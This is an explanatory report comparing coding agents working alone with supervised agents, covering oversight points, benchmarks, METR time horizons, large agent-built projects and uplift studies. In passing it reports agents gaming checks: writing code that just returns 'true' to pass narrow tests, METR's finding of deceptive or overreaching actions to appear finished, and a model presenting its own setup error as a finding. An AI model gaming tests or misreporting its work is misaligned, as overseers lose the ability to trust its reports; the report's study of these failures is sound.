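# How coding agents perform with and without human supervision, and where they still fail

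## What a coding agent does and where people can supervise it

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a software project, runs commands and tests in it, and decides its own next step. A developer gives it a request in ordinary language, and minutes or hours later the agent returns changed code with a short report. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot's cloud agent are well-known examples. Older coding assistants only completed the line a programmer was typing or answered questions in a chat window, and the programmer combined their output into working code.

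Agents spread quickly. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) counted 456,535 changes that five agents had proposed to projects on GitHub, the main hosting site for software, by 22 June 2025. About nine in ten came from Codex, which had been released five weeks earlier.

Some developers watch this work much more closely than others. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports an interview with an engineer who reads and approves every line. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM that forbids people to review code. Whether agents do better alone or under supervision depends on where in the work a person can step in and on what counts as better.

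### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model tools for searching, editing and running code. The model and harness together make the agent. Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The model takes in all the text so far and produces either a request to use a tool or a final message. After a request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model.

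Take a small online shop. Customers who forget a password can ask for a reset link by email, and somebody has written a script that asks for thousands of links in one customer's name. Her inbox fills up. The shop's code sits in a repository, which is the stored files of the project together with the history of their changes. A developer starts an agent there and types "Limit password resets to five per hour per account." A plausible run goes like this:

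1. The harness puts together the opening text: the request, a description of each tool, the permissions in force, and the project's standing instructions, which many teams keep in a file such as AGENTS.md.
2. The model asks for a search for "reset". The harness runs the search and adds the results.
3. The model reads the files. The login page already has a counter that blocks people after too many wrong passwords, so the model plans to reuse it.
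4. It edits the reset code and writes a test, a small program that sends six reset requests and checks that the shop accepts five and refuses the sixth.
5. It runs the project's tests. The new one fails, because the shop refuses the fifth request too.
6. The error message joins the text, the model corrects the comparison, and the tests pass.
7. The model asks for no further tool and writes a closing message: resets now stop at five per hour, all tests pass.

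Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* sorts such steps into gathering context, acting and verifying, and a longer run goes round them many times.

In Bolin's account, a run ends and control returns to the user when the model stops calling tools and sends a closing message, which may be a result or a question. The basic loop doesn't check that message against the code. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, the agent stops working on an ordinary request when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context. Users can set a stricter rule by writing a finishing condition with a goal command. A separate evaluator model then sends the agent back to work until the condition is met or the allowed attempts run out.

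A long run can fill the model's context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Bolin notes that one run could include hundreds of tool calls. When space runs short, the harness replaces the record with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost in the process, so an instruction such as "leave the login code alone" is safer in the project's instruction file than in the chat.

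### From a finished run to a merged change

The changed files now go into a pull request, a proposed change to the repository that shows every added and deleted line and lets other people comment. Merging the pull request accepts the change into the main version of the code. The shop's next release then applies the new reset limit to real customers.

"All tests pass" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agent wrote one of those tests itself. Researchers who compare agents usually rely on hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the agent cannot see or alter. For example, a hidden test might send six requests for the same account, with the address written sometimes as ana@ and sometimes as Ana@. If the agent's counter treats the two spellings as two accounts, it lets all six requests through. The change then fails the hidden test even though the agent reported it as finished,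 which makes it a silent miss.

The same change could also break something that used to work, which programmers call a regression. Here the reset limit shares a counter with the login page, so a customer who asks for five reset links can no longer log in. No existing test covers using both pages in a row, so all the tests still pass when the agent runs them.

McCarthy's team ran into a cruder version of the problem when its agents wrote code that just returned "true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. The team now writes end-to-end scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do, and often stores them outside the codebase, where the agent cannot rewrite them to suit its code.

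Models vary from one attempt to the next, so a single success proves little. If 31 of 50 fresh attempts at the reset-limit task pass the hidden tests, the estimated pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is 31/50, or 62%. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. With three attempts at this task, that chance is about 95%, but a person or program then has to pick out a successful attempt. For an agent that works alone and submits only one result, pass@1 is the relevant measure.

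### Where a person can enter

A person can shape the work at four points: when writing the specification, while the agent runs, when reviewing the pull request, and when monitoring the software after release.

The specification is the written statement of what a change must do. The developer's one-line request leaves out details such as what the sixth requester sees. If the shop answers "too many requests" only for addresses that belong to an account, an attacker can find out who its customers are. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) separates the specification of one feature from the standing specification of the whole system, and illustrates the difference with an invented payments service. Its engineers decided years ago to store all times in UTC, but wrote this down in a wiki that the agent never loads. Without a line about UTC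 in its standing instructions, the agent uses the server's local time, the tests pass, and the mistake turns up months later in the accounts.

Steering covers everything a person does between the request and the agent's closing message. Most agents offer a plan mode, in which the agent reads the repository and proposes its changes before it edits anything. The developer of the reset limit could see "reuse the login counter" in such a plan and object. But people may not read plans closely enough to do that. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners, and six of them described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the code later.

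A developer can also interrupt the agent, answer its questions, or approve its commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and its reply. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step in advance to intervening when something goes wrong. The figures are consistent with that interpretation, but they don't measure whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Most of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched a run live, and instead split the work into small tasks and looked at the result.

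Approving commands is also different from checking code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of requests for permission to run a command but reject 39% of plans. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of the company's subscriptions have started in a mode where an automated classifier approves commands. The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, not for bugs such as a counter that confuses ana@ with Ana@.

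The most familiar way to supervise a coding agent is to review its changes before they are merged. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that in a repository that requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change cannot supply the required approval, so someone else has to look. However, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's own review count as an approval. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files, but where it is on, a required approval no longer proves that a person read the change.

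After release, people can still monitor the software through error logs and customer complaints. The shop would learn about its login regression when locked-out customers write in. By then the mistake has done some harm, and other code may already depend on the faulty code.

### How much supervision "unsupervised" leaves

Work is unsupervised when no person steers the agent or checks its result between the request and the result's use. It is supervised when a person does either or both. In practice, people who let an agent work unsupervised usually stop steering it and reviewing its code before the merge, but they still write specifications and deal with whatever breaks.

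At StrongDM, for example, nobody reviews the code, but people put a good deal of judgement into the specifications and scenarios that drive the agents. The team also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Jira so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour, and a language model judges what share of the results would satisfy a user. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that also shipped a product without a line of handwritten code, under the motto "Humans steer. Agents execute." That team's work was supervised under the definition above, which does not depend on whether people wrote any of the code.

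Developers can give up supervision in stages. Anthropic classifies ways of running an agent by what the person hands off, and the reset limit could be built in any of these ways. In an ordinary session, the developer hands over some of the checking, then looks at the result and writes the next message. With a goal such as "stop when every reset test passes, or after five tries", the developer also hands over the decision to stop. A timer can start the agent every few minutes to answer review comments. When the developer hands over the most, an agent reads the shop's complaints every hour, finds the one about the flooded inbox and fixes the problem without the developer requesting it. The agent's specification is then a general instruction that somebody wrote weeks before.

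Few developers seem to want to supervise a coding agent constantly or not at all. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable autonomy for coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) draws a comparison with cars, where driving automation is graded in six levels and the question is which level suits which road. It argues that reviewing everything uses up the time the agent saved, while reviewing nothing leaves a regulated company without evidence that anyone was in charge.

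Benchmarks also belong on this scale. An agent that solves a benchmark task "alone" has typically received a well-specified problem, while the shop's developer supplied only one sentence. People also wrote the benchmark's hidden tests in advance.

### What "outperform" can mean

An agent working alone might outperform a supervised one by getting more tasks correct, taking less human time, costing less, needing fewer repairs later, or better fitting the organisation's technical values. Those values are what the organisation wants from its code beyond correct behaviour: its conventions, the outside packages it permits, the risks it accepts, and its priorities among speed, simplicity and safety. A reset limit can work perfectly and still conflict with them, for instance if it adds a new database when the organisation wants as few components as possible.

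These measures can easily disagree. The two invented result lines below cover 100 requests like the one for the reset limit and price a developer's time at $90 an hour.

| | Pass hidden tests | Developer time per request | Cost per request, with computing | Need repair within three months | Follow the team's conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 78 | 4 minutes | $9 | 19 | 61 |
| Agent with steering and review | 86 | 31 minutes | $50 | 8 | 90 |

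The agent alone is much faster and has a much lower initial cost, but it does worse on every other measure. Which option is better overall depends on the cost of a repair, which the table omits. Supervision costs $4,100 more over the hundred requests and avoids 11 repairs, so it saves money if the average repair costs more than about $373, or a little over four hours of a developer's time. Repairs may well cost that much for a company that has to trace why customers cannot log in. For a prototype that nobody will keep, the agent alone is probably the better choice, at four minutes per request.

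In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot work for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. With the agent, task correctness rose by 35% on average and participants spent about half as much time, but they wanted to better understand what it had produced. Because a person worked with the AI in both conditions, the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have performed alone. The models date from spring 2025.

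Li and colleagues found that in popular GitHub projects, Copilot's agent finished half of its pull requests within 13 minutes, but the projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than those of human developers. They interpret the lower acceptance rate as a sign of lower quality. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, though, because maintainers also reject working code that they did not ask for or do not want to maintain.

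## What agents complete without help

By late 2026, a coding agent working alone can rebuild an entire program if it has something exact to check its work against. It fails far more often when nobody has defined the right answer precisely, or when the code is unusually complex. People also contributed more to most of the impressive results than readers would guess from the headline numbers.

### SWE-bench and its successors

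From 2023 to 2025, researchers mostly judged coding agents by SWE-bench. Each task gives the agent a real issue, usually a bug report, from a popular open-source Python project, along with the project's code. The agent edits the code to resolve the issue, and it passes if its change satisfies tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the same problem.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces the rise in SWE-bench scores. GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the tasks when a search program chose which files to show it. SWE-agent, an early harness that let the model navigate the files and run commands, raised that to about 12.5%. The best systems passed 50% in late 2024 and 70% in late 2025. The later scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks with verified solutions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the early ones, but the choice of subset can't account for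 most of a rise that large.

A change can also pass the tests without being ready to merge. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned that this kind of automatic scoring may overestimate how agents perform in practice, because the tests don't cover things like formatting and general code quality.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it left SWE-bench out of its coding results and reported newer benchmarks instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists these scores, each the best that a model reached at any effort setting:

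| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% | 53.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 69.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 72.7% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% | 43.6% |

The six models score within seven percentage points of each other on DeepSWE but are almost forty points apart on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second on one and last on the other, so a single benchmark is a poor guide to what an agent can do alone. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra written guidance to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and avoid unrelated cleanup. A team could put the same guidance in its AGENTS.md file, but OpenAI mentions it only for Astra, so the comparison may slightly favour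 that model.

Among newer models, the most capable overall isn't necessarily the best at software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra led the general index but scored 164 on a combined index of software-engineering benchmarks, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in November in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which uses 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they call it "bad at software engineering".

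### How long a task an agent can finish

A score of 58% means little without knowing how hard the tasks are. METR therefore measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to complete most of the tasks, runs each agent on every task six times, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

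p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon a good deal. If β is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon reaches 80% success only on tasks of three hours or less.

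The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than the average suggests. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the inconsistent third, three attempts per task would solve 62.5% of all these tasks at least once, compared with 87.5% if it had an even chance on every task.

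Horizons quickly grew too long for METR to measure reliably with its tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated, rather than measured, how long those took humans. In May 2026, METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

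Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the exact hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to compare how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

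In November 2026, METR replaced the measurement that models had outgrown, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two tasks are not ordinary programming, but developers use the same kind of judgement when they decide what a feature should do or whether it is worth building.

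### Work that would take a person weeks

The best evidence that agents can code unsupervised for very long periods comes from tasks where they recreate existing software. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI in which an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agent must also use a different programming language from the original, and current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

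In a benchmark like this, the existing program already determines what every command should output, so the agent only has to work out how to produce that output. Most software projects have no such reference. In the online shop, translating the old checkout page into another language would be similar to the benchmark. "Limit password resets to five per hour per account" is a far smaller job, but no existing program shows what a user should see on the sixth request.

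METR's report describes a similar pattern. Agents finished projects of days or weeks where progress was easy to verify, such as reimplementing a program, looking for security holes or making code faster. They were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

Even when work is easy to check, an agent may find a way to pass the check without doing the work. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. Before publishing a time-horizon measurement, METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such cheating in the runs, and several people then examine the suspicious ones. The agents work on these tasks alone, but their scores depend on human review.

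### Real tasks at OpenAI and Epoch AI

Agents succeed less often on everyday work inside a company, which is rarely specified as neatly as a benchmark task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reported how agents perform on tasks from the company's own researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

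Better models may explain only part of that improvement. The mix of tasks changed over the same months, so researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. If so, 46% would be an overestimate for two-to-four-hour research tasks in general, because researchers have little reason to delegate tasks they expect an agent to get wrong.

Agents' success also depends heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs a finished model to produce answers. A team therefore can't rely on an average success rate to decide which jobs to leave to an agent.

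Much of the agents' success on longer tasks has also depended on human help. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report from that month also announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, so this claim is compatible with agents failing about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks when nobody intervenes.

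In the October figures, "without anyone stepping in" means that nobody steered the run. The researcher who delegated the task can still read the result and discard it, so the work isn't fully unsupervised as defined here. Anthropic's comparable figure involves even more supervision. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate.

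Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such company data undermines the long horizons that people extrapolate from METR's work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are weak evidence, because they compare different tasks and rely on converting scores from another index into METR's hours. But it is believable that the companies' figures would be lower. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and says an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours than to what an experienced employee could.

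Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models five categories of regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with those two newer models and four others, and again none met the standard for employees.

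The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, but even technical work went wrong when it called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models rather than a result of its own setup. In another task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but Fable produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

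Hong and colleagues point out that when work meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix each mistake. But Fable 5.1 already made acceptable basic charts on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

### How people and agents made the largest builds

Four projects that agents built in 2026 are much larger than anything in OpenAI's or Epoch's tests. In two of them, the agents had an existing program to copy.

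Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes porting it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. The goal was unusually precise because the new version had to do what the old one did. Bun's tests are largely written in JavaScript and TypeScript, so the same tests can check both versions.

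One engineer supervised the port but can't have read all the code. If the Rust version is about as long as the original, that would have meant reading nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 a minute for eight hours. The engineer could only have steered the agents and relied on tests and selective checks for most of the code.

GitHub's rewrite was slower and involved more people. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that is right, the saving was large, but these agents were supervised, and they too started from a working program.

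Claude's C compiler came closer to unsupervised work. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents write one in Rust without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile Linux, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of about $20,000.

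Carlini left the coding to the agents but put a lot of work into their tests. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. He then built a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler, so each agent could look for a different bug. The agents made each change without help, but a person noticed that they were stuck and redesigned the test. GCC also gave them a correct result to compare with theirs, and their compiler still depended on GCC for one small part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

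The company behind Cursor went furthest in leaving agents alone. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes hundreds of its agents working for close to a week on a web browser, later known as FastRender. People set the goal and designed a system in which some agents planned the work and others carried it out. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code. Outside developers found that many of the published versions did not compile, and that the browser relied on existing libraries for some important parts. A later version could display real web pages, with visible glitches.

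FastRender had the least supervision of the four and the weakest result, but that doesn't prove that supervision made the difference. A browser is a very large project, and FastRender's agents used older models than the Bun and GitHub rewrites did. The number of lines is also weak evidence of success, since a million lines can contain a lot of unnecessary code.

Newer models can build smaller projects from a single request. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the keyboard's two control apps to work out how to change the lights and detect movements of the knob and joystick, then produced six playable games on its first attempt. Mollick supplied only the goal and the hardware, and he checked the result by playing.

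Mollick also asked Fable to turn a notoriously hard literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, into a website that would be fun to use. He thinks the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But he had to redirect the agent several times. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the poems' rhythms without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but had caught none of them itself. Mollick could not always tell whether the agent lacked taste or he had failed to say what he wanted.

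## Direct comparisons of agents alone with human–agent teams

Mollick's corrections improved the literature website, but we can't tell from one case how often a person's help makes a difference, or whether the agent would have done as well on another attempt. To find out, researchers need an experiment that gives the same work to agents alone and to agents working with people. Several studies resemble such an experiment, but most compare something else.

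### The experiment that would settle it

A direct comparison could use a few hundred requests of the kind developers make, including some as brief as the shop's request for a reset limit. Researchers would keep the model, the harness and the written request the same throughout, and randomly assign each request to one of three arms. In the first, the agent would work alone, and graders would evaluate its first finished change. In the second, a developer would review the finished change and could repair it or send it back. In the third, a developer could also steer the agent from the start. Graders who don't know which arm produced a change would run hidden tests on it and decide whether they would merge it.

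Random assignment matters because developers choose which tasks to delegate. Without it, a study can't rule out that its results reflect differences in the work agents were given. This limits comparisons of how long code from Devin and code from supervised tools survive, and comparisons of a project's speed and complexity before and after it adopts agents.

Giving all three arms the same computing power does not equalise their budgets, because the supervised arms also get a developer's time, which isn't counted. At the invented prices used earlier, supervision adds $41 to each request, while another attempt by the agent costs about $3 in computing. The same money would buy 13 more attempts. A fair experiment would give the lone agent those extra attempts and would need an automatic way to pick the best one.

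The result can also depend on the time limit. In an older study, METR compared agents with 61 machine-learning experts on seven research tasks. With two hours each, all the agents did better than the people. With eight hours, the people did better than the best agent. Those agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the ranking is out of date, but testing only one of the two time limits would not have shown that the ranking reversed.

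The experiment also has to be large. Suppose the agent alone passes the hidden tests 78% of the time and the supervised agent 86%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. That comes to 358. At 31 minutes per request, the steering arm alone would take about 185 hours of developer time.

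A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a smaller experiment with about 50 tasks that take a person with AI an hour on average, at a cost of roughly $10,000 for each new model. One of its four designs compares the performance of a person working with AI to that of the AI alone, a difference the post calls the "cyborg gap". But with 50 tasks per arm, graded pass or fail, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as a rise in the pass rate from 78% to 96%. Giving both arms the same 50 tasks would help, as would grading quality on a finer scale.

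The post also warns that people differ a lot in ability, so a simple experiment may reveal little about the gap in general. A senior engineer who knows the shop's code might catch the shared login counter at once, while a newcomer might approve it. The result therefore depends on the developers tested as much as on the model.

### METR's trials of people with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial compared developers' work with and without access to AI, so it doesn't show how agents alone compare with human–agent teams. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

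A developer was in charge in both arms of the trial, so it didn't measure what the AI would have produced on its own after the initial request. A task that took an hour by hand took about 71 minutes with AI. Perhaps the AI would have failed alone and the developer spent the extra 11 minutes on repairs, or perhaps it would have succeeded and the developer spent them reading correct code.

The result is also an uncertain answer to METR's own question. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that, if the effect of AI varied between repeated trials as much as effects vary in medical and economic experiments, plausible results would range from AI reducing the time taken by 55% to increasing it by 193%. It puts the probability of a slowdown in early 2025 between 66% and 79%.

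METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and the 47 new ones an estimated 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial was losing developers and tasks that would have shown a larger speed-up.

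Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide a large effect. For example, suppose nine tasks take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI then cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, or by 28%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the measured saving is zero.

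METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also made recruitment harder. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was hard to tell how long each task took. In February 2026, METR announced that it would change the design. Its options included shorter and better-paid experiments, surveys, records of real work, and giving everyone the same task.

The experiment with an agent-only arm would avoid the worst of this problem, because no participant has to give up AI. Once the requests are ready, only the supervised arms need volunteers, who must be willing to check an agent's work.

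Such a comparison would still be hard to interpret, because people change what they work on when they have AI. In a note from May 2026, METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift: the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on the tasks they choose now, and the increase in the value of their work. Suppose the shop's developer used to spend an eight-hour day repairing the checkout page, and the same repair now takes six hours with AI. Her uplift on old tasks is 1.33. But with AI, she instead spends the day building small internal tools that would have taken 40 hours by hand, so her uplift on new tasks is 5. If the tools are worth 50% more than the checkout repair, the uplift in value is only 1.5.

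The result of comparing supervised and unsupervised agents depends on which tasks are used. A set of old tasks would include work that nobody would now give to an agent alone, while a set of new tasks would overrepresent work that agents already do well.

### The 2026 pilot

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, released on 30 November 2026, used the fixed-task design. Every participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

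This meets several conditions of the ideal experiment, because everyone had the same task, models were assigned at random, and the outcome was a measured running time, which avoids the possible bias of a human grader. But both groups were people working with a model, so the 1.8 reflects the benefit of a newer model and doesn't show how much a person adds to the model's performance.

The result is consistent with almost any level of performance by Fable 5 alone. It might have matched the Opus teams by itself, in which case the participants spent 4.4 hours on something one prompt could have produced. Or it might have stalled after the first easy improvement, and the participants supplied every important idea after that. To tell these apart, we would need to compare Fable 5 teams with Fable 5 alone on the same script.

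Such a comparison would also need a different unit. METR counts the hours a person actively works, and an agent running alone uses none after the opening request. Elapsed time, computing cost or total cost would apply to both agents alone and human–agent teams.

Even then, results from one script would be weak evidence about ordinary software work. Making code faster is one of the jobs agents do best alone, because they can time every version and keep the fastest. If people didn't help with that job, they might still help a great deal with the reset limit, because nobody has written down what the sixth requester should see.

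### Copilot against agent

The user study by Chen and colleagues, in which 20 students worked with both GitHub Copilot and the OpenHands agent, gives slightly more evidence about the person's contribution because the researchers chose tasks that existing agents had not solved. The tasks were bug fixes and new features in real projects, along with some research and data-analysis problems. The study has no agent-only arm, but this selection is a rough substitute for one. The students solved more of the tasks with OpenHands than with Copilot.

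Luck probably explains some of the students' success on tasks that agents had failed. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time, a researcher who picks that task after a failed attempt will still see the agent succeed in 30% of new attempts, even without a student's help. The agents that had failed may also have been weaker than the one in the study, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. An agent-only arm with the same model and the same 40 minutes would have separated the students' help from both effects.

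The selection also biases the comparison in favor of people. A person can hardly make the result worse on a task that an agent can't do alone, but can only make the work more expensive or introduce mistakes on a task that the agent always gets right. A set made entirely of either kind would decide the result in advance, so the ideal experiment has to draw its tasks from developers' actual requests.

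The students' contribution is less clear than the agent's. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the saved time to the agent's ability to debug and set up complicated software environments by itself. None of the students had used a coding agent before, so people who supervise agents every day might have added more. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, although they had no obvious reason to understate the human contribution.

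### A misreported 53%

PYMNTS's *Vibe Coding Won't Replace Humans Anytime Soon, Data Shows* reports that removing human feedback reduced the accuracy of agents' code by 53% and increased task time by 19%. It attributes both figures to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025). Vibe coding means building software by trying out the result instead of reading the code.

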